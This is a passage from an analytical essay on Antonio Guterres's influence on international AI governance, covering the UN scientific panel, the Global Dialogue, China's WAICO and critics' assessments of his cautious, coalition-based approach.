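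The interests of developing countries better explain the choice of the UN. They had the votes there and few seats elsewhere, and they would have wanted a say whoever was Secretary-General. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported Xi's claim that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South". This is China's account of its motives, but 28 other founders signed, which suggests that the demand was real and that the UN had not met it.

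The panel and the Dialogue are closer to what Guterres's experts advised than to what developing countries wanted most, which was help with building AI capacity. This is some evidence of his influence, although these two were also the cheapest of the proposals.

The diplomats who led the negotiations on the Compact and resolution 79/325 decided what to keep and what to drop, and without them Guterres's proposals would have remained reports. But negotiators usually need something to start from, and he supplied much of it.

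The OECD, G7, Council of Europe and White House arrangements and the summits would almost certainly exist in much the same form without Guterres, and WAICO probably would too. The General Assembly would probably have adopted resolutions on AI, given American and Chinese interest. A UN scientific panel might have come later or not at all, and a different Secretary-General would have proposed different members. It is easiest to argue that he influenced the Compact and the panel, and very hard to find his influence in the rules that AI companies now follow.

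### Judgements of his record

Most published judgements cover one institution or one part of Guterres's leadership, not his whole AI record. The UN's own accounts are the most favourable. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres called the UN "the world's principal venue for collective focus on this transformative technology". This is a fair description of how many countries take part, but not of the UN's effects on companies. The timeline in Johnson's article for the UN's news service goes straight from Guterres's 2017 warning to the Advisory Body of 2023, leaving out the OECD principles and even UNESCO's recommendation, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody else was working on the problem.

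JURIST's *UN secretary general discusses future of AI accountability* assigns credit more carefully, describing Guterres as promoting the UN's initiatives and the General Assembly as forming the panel. Among outside experts, the Council on Foreign Relations thought the panel could shape global governance, while McNeil and Tucker and colleagues were critical. The American government was also critical. Some of these critics want the UN to do more to restrain companies, while others want it to leave AI alone.

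As Guterres prepared to take office, Ponzio and Schroeder, in *A Fool's Errand?*, advised him to lead the UN through modest changes that would accumulate and "smart coalitions" of governments and other groups, rather than attempt a grand transformation. His work on AI closely resembles this approach. It suits an organisation that needs the agreement of 193 governments, but seven years passed between the first expert group and the resolution, which is a very long time in AI.

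*Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (Schroeder, 2017) described Guterres's early UN reforms as cautious and "accommodating to major powers", but said they could lead to significant change. That description fits only part of his record on AI. He was accommodating to China in Shanghai, and for years he asked for little on civilian AI that a major power would have refused. But he kept demanding a weapons treaty that Russia and the United States opposed, and he sent the General Assembly his 40 nominees for the panel even though the United States had already rejected the idea behind it.
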